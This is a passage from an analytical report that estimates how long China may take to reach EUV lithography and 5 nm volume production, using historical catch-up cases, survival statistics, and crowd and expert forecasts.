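"Wafers per hour" counts every pass through the machine, and each wafer needs one pass per EUV layer. Patel gives 20 EUV layers for a 3 nm wafer, about 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime (the share of time the machines are running). A 5 nm wafer needs fewer layers, so using 20 slightly understates the output. The rate of 75 an hour is well below the 220 that ASML advertises for its newest standard machine, probably because such ratings are based on less light per exposure than many real layers need. The largest chip an EUV machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, and about 60 fit on a wafer.

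ASML's machines were once far slower, processing a little over 10 wafers an hour in 2014, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. The article also reports an average uptime of about 75% around 2019, when commercial production began. The table applies the formula to one prototype and to two factories with ten machines each. The mature factory uses Patel's speed and uptime. The other speeds and uptimes, and all the yields, are invented.

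| | Prototype | Early factory | Mature factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Wafers per hour | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Uptime | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| EUV exposures per year | 10,950 | 876,000 | 5.9 million |
| Finished wafers per year | about 550 | 43,800 | about 296,000 |
| Yield | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Good chips per year | about 1,600 | about 526,000 | about 10.6 million |

The prototype would be enough for an announcement and a few small computing clusters. The mature factory makes 20 times as many good chips as the early one with the same number of machines, because its machines are 3.75 times as fast and run 1.8 times as much of the time, and its yield is three times as high. A forecast that gives only the number of machines could therefore be wrong about output by a factor of 20.

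If each AI processor contains two of these chips, the early factory could supply about 263,000 processors a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 without EUV, though each would be less powerful. China's first EUV factory might therefore add only a modest amount to the country's computing power.

Counting memory would reduce the number further. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems takes about 2 million EUV exposures, including 1.1 million for the 3 nm wafers, with most of the rest for memory. At that rate, the early factory's machines could support 0.44 gigawatts a year with the leaders' yields, or about 0.15 gigawatts if yields were a third as high for every kind of chip. OpenAI alone had roughly 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Making the chips for that much capacity in one year would take about 140 machines at the early factory's level,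 or seven at the mature one's.

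## Turning the cases into an estimate

The countries and companies that caught up in chipmaking or lithography took about 15 years on average. Many others tried and did not catch up, and counting them nearly triples the estimate. The calculations here are illustrative because they rest on only fourteen attempts.

### Fourteen attempts

In the table, an attempt succeeds when the follower matches or passes the leader in volume production or sales. Catch-up time runs from the start of the follower's serious attempt, so South Korea's begins in 1983 rather than with Samsung's first chip business in 1974. For toolmakers, tool access means access to lenses, lamps and other parts.

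| Attempt | Start | Years behind near the start | Finish line | Years | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, state factories | 1956 | about 9 (first transistor) | not reached by 2000 | 44 | mostly old machines |
| Soviet Union | 1962 | about 3 | not reached by 1991 | 29 | embargo, with leaks |
| Japan, DRAM | 1965 | up to 3 (in 1971–73) | first with the 64K chip, 1980 | 15 | free |
| Nikon, steppers | 1976 | 2–4 | level with GCA, 1985 | 9 | free |
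| East Germany, memory | 1977 | up to 9 | not reached by 1990 | 13 | embargo |
| Inmos (Britain), memory | 1978 | unclear | not reached by 1989 | 11 | free |
| South Korea, DRAM | 1983 | 4 | first with the 16M chip, 1991 | 8 | free |
| ASML, lithography | 1984 | unclear | market lead, 2002 | 18 | free |
| Siemens and Philips, memory | 1984 | unclear | not reached by 1990 | 6 | free |
| TSMC (Taiwan), logic | 1987 | unclear | ahead of Intel, 2018 | 31 | free |
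| SMIC (China), logic | 2000 | 4–5 | still open | 26 so far | no EUV since 2019 |
| SMEE (China), lithography | 2002 | about 20 (in 2011) | still open | 24 so far | no new Zeiss lenses |
| YMTC (China), flash memory | 2016 | unclear | level with the leaders, 2022 | 6 | free until 2022 |
| CXMT (China), DRAM | 2016 | unclear | still open | 10 so far | restricted since 2022 |

China may have slightly more access than the table shows. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had gone missing. A single machine would be useful to take apart, but it could not supply a chip industry.

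No attempt in the table would count as a success if success meant leading-edge production without foreign machines. South Korea and Taiwan never tried to do that, so their records are little help in estimating how hard it is.

### The attempts people forget

Inmos and the Siemens–Philips project rarely appear in lists of precedents. The British government set up Inmos in 1978 with £50 million. The company hired experienced American engineers, built factories in Colorado and Wales, and sold fast memory chips. It later became better known for the transputer, a processor designed to work in large groups. The government sold its stake to the electronics and music company Thorn EMI in 1984, and the European chipmaker SGS-Thomson bought Inmos in 1989.

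Siemens and Philips started a joint memory chip project in 1984, with subsidies from the West German and Dutch governments. The project cost DM5 billion, several times the budget of Japan's VLSI project, and both companies could buy any chipmaking machine on the market. Even so, Siemens licensed Toshiba's one-megabit chip because its own would have come too late, and Philips gave up on its part of the project, static memory, in 1990.

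Leaving out attempts that have not succeeded shortens the estimate in two ways. A forecaster who asks only how long Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took assumes that the next country will succeed. A forecaster who relies on one well-known success may also happen to pick a quick one. By the finish lines in the table, South Korea took eight years and Taiwan took 31.

Six of the fourteen attempts succeeded, or 43%. That rate is probably still too high, because the table omits the dozen or so prominent Chinese projects that failed after 2014, lithography makers such as Eaton that never led, and Daewoo, which stopped competing in memory chips in the 1980s.

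### Counting attempts that have not finished

SMIC has been trying to catch up for 26 years, and nobody knows how long it will need in total. Leaving it out makes the average catch-up time too short, because slow attempts are more likely than fast ones to be unfinished when a forecaster counts them.

The six successful attempts took 14.5 years on average. The other eight had lasted an average of 20.4 years when they ended or, if still under way, by 2026. If all eight had succeeded on the last day they were observed, the average for all 14 attempts would be 17.9 years. The true average must be higher, because none of the eight had succeeded by then.

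A simple way to use the unfinished cases is to count the years in which each follower was trying and divide the number of successes by the total:

yearly rate = successes / total years of trying = 6 / 250 = 2.4%.

SMIC adds 26 years to the total but no success. If the chance of catching up were 2.4% every year, a follower would have a 22% chance of catching up within ten years (1 − 0.976^10) and would need about 29 years for an even chance. With only six successes, the data are consistent with a true annual rate anywhere from about 0.9% to 5.2%.

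Changing which years are counted has a modest effect on the rate. Following Siemens's memory business until its successor went bankrupt in 2009 would add 19 years and lower the rate to 2.2%. Dropping China's state factories, which did little advanced work for much of their 44 years, would raise it to 2.9%.

The assumption of a constant chance is more doubtful, since nobody in the table caught up in under six years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, avoids that assumption. At each success, it takes the share of attempts still running at that age that did not succeed, and multiplies these shares. For example, when South Korea succeeded after eight years, twelve attempts had lasted that long, so the share is 11/12. By this method, 66% of attempts are still behind after 15 years, 55% after 18 and 28% after 31. The median catch-up time is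 therefore 31 years, close to the 29 from the simple rate. But the drop from 55% to 28% depends entirely on TSMC and China's state factories, the only attempts in the table that lasted 31 years.

Both methods assume that an abandoned attempt would have had an average chance of success had it continued. That is optimistic for Inmos, since owners tend to sell projects that are going badly.

### What thirty Soviet years rule out

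No state under a full embargo has caught up, so the simple rate for embargoed states is zero, but success may still be possible. If the yearly chance of success is p, the chance of no success in n years is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The Soviet Union tried for about 30 years and failed. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a yearly chance of success above roughly 10% (3/30). A follower with a 10% chance each year would have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years, so the Soviet record alone doesn't rule out fairly quick success. Adding East Germany's 13 years lowers the limit to about 7%.

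Even that limit overstates the evidence, because the formula treats each year as an independent trial. The Soviet Union had much the same ministries, factories and suppliers in 1976 as in 1975, and if it was years behind in December, it could not have caught up by January. The thirty years are closer to a single trial. At the same confidence level, one failure in one trial rules out only a chance of success above 95%. Two failures, if East Germany counts as a separate trial, rule out a chance above 78%. But the two countries shared an economic system and an embargo, so even counting them as two trials is questionable.

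The embargoed cases therefore add much less statistical evidence than they seem to. Specific problems, such as the low yields and poor materials in Soviet factories, are better reasons to expect an embargo to slow a country down.

### How the answer moves with the class

The next table applies the simple rate to different reference classes. The figure for EUV alone includes ASML's 23 years, plus ten years each for Nikon and Canon before they gave up on the technology. The ten-year figure is a guess.

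| Reference class | Successes / years | Yearly rate | Chance within 10 years | Years to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 6 / 87 | 6.9% | 51% | 10 |
| Chipmakers with free tool access throughout | 3 / 71 | 4.2% | 35% | 16 |
| Lithography makers before EUV | 2 / 51 | 3.9% | 33% | 17 |
| All fourteen attempts | 6 / 250 | 2.4% | 22% | 29 |
| EUV alone | 1 / 43 | 2.3% | 21% | 29 |
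| Chinese attempts | 1 / 110 | 0.9% | 9% | 76 |
| Embargoed states | 0 / 42 | 0–7% | 0–51% | at least 10 |

A forecaster could defend using several of these classes for China's EUV effort, and they give ten-year chances from 9% to 35%. The 51% from the class of successful attempts is not defensible, because that class excludes failures by design.

The Chinese class has the lowest rate above zero, but 44 of its 110 years come from factories that ran under central planning and mostly had old machines. Its one success, YMTC, came in the last ten years. China's recent record is better than its historical average, though one company is weak evidence of how much better.

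Most of the followers in these classes also had to catch a leader that kept improving, while China only has to reach the level ASML and TSMC reached around 2020. This difference makes the classes' rates too low for EUV. But China has to build both the machines and a supply chain for them, which makes the rates too high. Nobody has measured either effect, so a ten-year chance of about 20–35% is only a reasonable starting point.

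### A fast spell is weak evidence

Forecasters can also measure how fast a follower has been gaining and extend the trend. These are the main spells for which the history gives a value of r, the follower's speed relative to the leader's:

| Follower | Period | r | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 1973–1980 | 1.43 | took the lead in the 64K generation |
| Soviet Union | 1975–1985 | 1.6 | never drew level |
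| Samsung | 1984–1991 | 1.6 | took the lead |
| China | 1995–2003 | 3 | lag grew from 2 years to 5 by 2025 |
| SMIC | 2019–2025 | 0.83 | still open |

According to US government figures, the Soviet Union reduced its lag behind the West by about 0.6 years each year from 1975 to 1985, about the same pace at which Samsung gained on Japan after 1983. By 1985 the Soviet lag was about five years. A forecaster who extended the trend that year would have expected parity in 5/0.6, or 8.3, years, in 1993. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having caught up.

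The starting lag in that calculation is doubtful, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which published the figures, did not extend the trend. It saw little prospect that the Soviet Union could rely less on Western technology in the 1980s or 1990s without falling further behind. It blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West, none of which the imported machines had changed.

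China's period of rapid catch-up was even more misleading. In 2003 China was two years behind with an r of 3, which implies parity in 2/(3 − 1) = 1 year. More than twenty years later, SMIC was five years behind.

Samsung also imported nearly all its machines, so imports alone don't explain why some fast spells ended early. But Samsung shortened its lag over several chip generations in a row, while China made a single jump when SMIC opened modern factories, and the Soviet figure compares only two dates. Repeated gains like Samsung's are much better evidence that the follower can take the next step itself.

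China's EUV prototype looks more like SMIC's jump than Samsung's climb. If the effort started in 2021, its r up to 2025 was 2.3 to 2.8, and extending that pace gives 5 nm volume production between 2029 and 2031. But former ASML employees and salvaged parts helped most with the first machine. Kahneman and Tversky's correction suggests how to discount such a pace. Take ASML's own speed, an r of 1, as the average and 2.5 as the intuitive estimate, and suppose that early speed predicts later speed with a correlation of 0.3. The corrected r is then

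1 + 0.3 × (2.5 − 1) = 1.45,

which moves the date to between 2033 and 2035. The correlation of 0.3 is invented. With a correlation of zero, the date goes back to 2037–2039.

SMIC's slow pace since 2019 should be discounted in the same way. An r of 0.83 implies that SMIC will never catch up, but that figure is based on two process launches, and a forecaster in 1995 could have drawn the same conclusion about China just before its fastest period.

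### What crowds have forecast

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probability estimates from volunteers, asked two questions about Chinese lithography in October and November 2024. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) concerned immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required at least 90 wafers an hour by 1 January 2030. Each threshold was about half the speed of one of ASML's latest models, and machines used only for research or demonstration didn't count. The crowd gave the immersion machine a 37% chance and the EUV machine 45%.

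RAND chose not to score the immersion forecast, but it can already be scored because the answer is almost certainly no. SMIC was testing a Chinese machine in 2025, but The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported the start of manufacturing only in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the first machines were for validating production lines, and nobody had disclosed how many wafers they could process. The usual score for a probability forecast is the squared error, here 0.37², or 0.14. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25, so the crowd did better than guessing but gave too much weight to a breakthrough within 13 months.

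RAND planned from the start to compare the crowd with its own analysts, according to Ying Yi Dang, the fellow who helped write the questions, on the RAND Forecasting Initiative website. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* published the comparison in May 2026. The experts used the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. They were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to a ThinkTankWeekly summary of the same name (2026). Only the immersion deadline had passed by then, so that finding can rest on only one outcome. The answer to that question was no, so any group that gave a probability below 37% would have looked more accurate, whether through better judgement or general pessimism.

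The EUV question, to which the crowd gives a 45% chance, is still open. That forecast amounts to about 11% a year, more than four times the rate for all fourteen attempts. Part of the difference is justified, because building one machine that is fast enough is easier than leading a market.

Forecasters on the public site Metaculus have been more optimistic still. Around September 2025, they gave an 80% chance of a yes to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), and later raised it to 90%. In Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process*, 51 forecasters gave an 87% chance that a Chinese factory will use EUV in volume before 2033. If they were looking about seven years ahead, that is roughly a 25% chance each year, ten times the rate for the fourteen attempts. This second question's title doesn't require Chinese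 machines, so the answer might also be yes if export controls ended.

The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was April 2028 in one snapshot, and June and May 2027 in later ones. These dates are about ten years earlier than the AI Futures Project's, largely because a single working machine might count as success. Part of this forecast can also be scored. Around September 2025, forecasters gave China about a one-in-four chance of succeeding before 20 March 2026, but the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer five months after that date.

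Metaculus also gave a 37% chance that a Chinese immersion machine would be in use at scale by 2026. The answer looks like no, whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year, because Chinese factories have received only a handful of machines and are still testing them. Another forecast gave an 80% chance of use in volume production before 2028. It is still open, and looks much more plausible now that about 20 machines are due in 2027.

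### What experts have forecast

In a 2021 survey, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. Their answers would be hard to score because "competitive" could refer to price, technology or sales. The reasoning in the accompanying brief is more useful. CSET judged that catching up in chipmaking equipment would be hard but not impossible for a country with China's resources, and that China probably had more money than the industry could spend well. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers abroad, and few returned, but those who did often got top jobs. The EUV prototype's dependence on former ASML staff suggests that CSET was right to worry about a small number of people.

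ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which could be a lag or a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* also says that a Chinese EUV machine and its supply chain will take 10 to 15 years "at best", which points to 2034–2039. If the figure is a lag, China was at ASML's level of 2009 to 2014, and at ASML's pace it would reach 5 nm production between 2030 and 2035, four years earlier than under the forecast reading.

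In March 2026 Dylan Patel predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML's EUV machines fit the "pre-commercial" description from 2006 to 2019. Patel's EUV forecast could therefore come true while China is still anywhere from one to fourteen years away from 5 nm volume production, assuming it then moves at ASML's pace. The DUV forecast is clearer, but nobody can score either forecast before 2030.

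Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also named 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* quotes him as calling it "just a matter of time". Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and a forecast that export controls will soon fail supports its case for being allowed to.

Experts who specify volume production give later dates. The bank UBS, cited by TrendForce (2026), said in September 2026 that China could make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade. UBS placed China at about ASML's 2004 level, which at ASML's pace means 5 nm production around 2042. It saw a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers as a sign of progress, although patents are weaker evidence than wafers. Ahn Jin-ho, the South Korean EUV specialist, similarly said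 in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within ten years.

UBS and Ahn gave no probabilities. If "unlikely" means a 10–30% chance, their view fits the ten-year estimates of 21–22% from the whole set of cases and the EUV class, but conflicts with the 87% on Metaculus for volume production before 2033.
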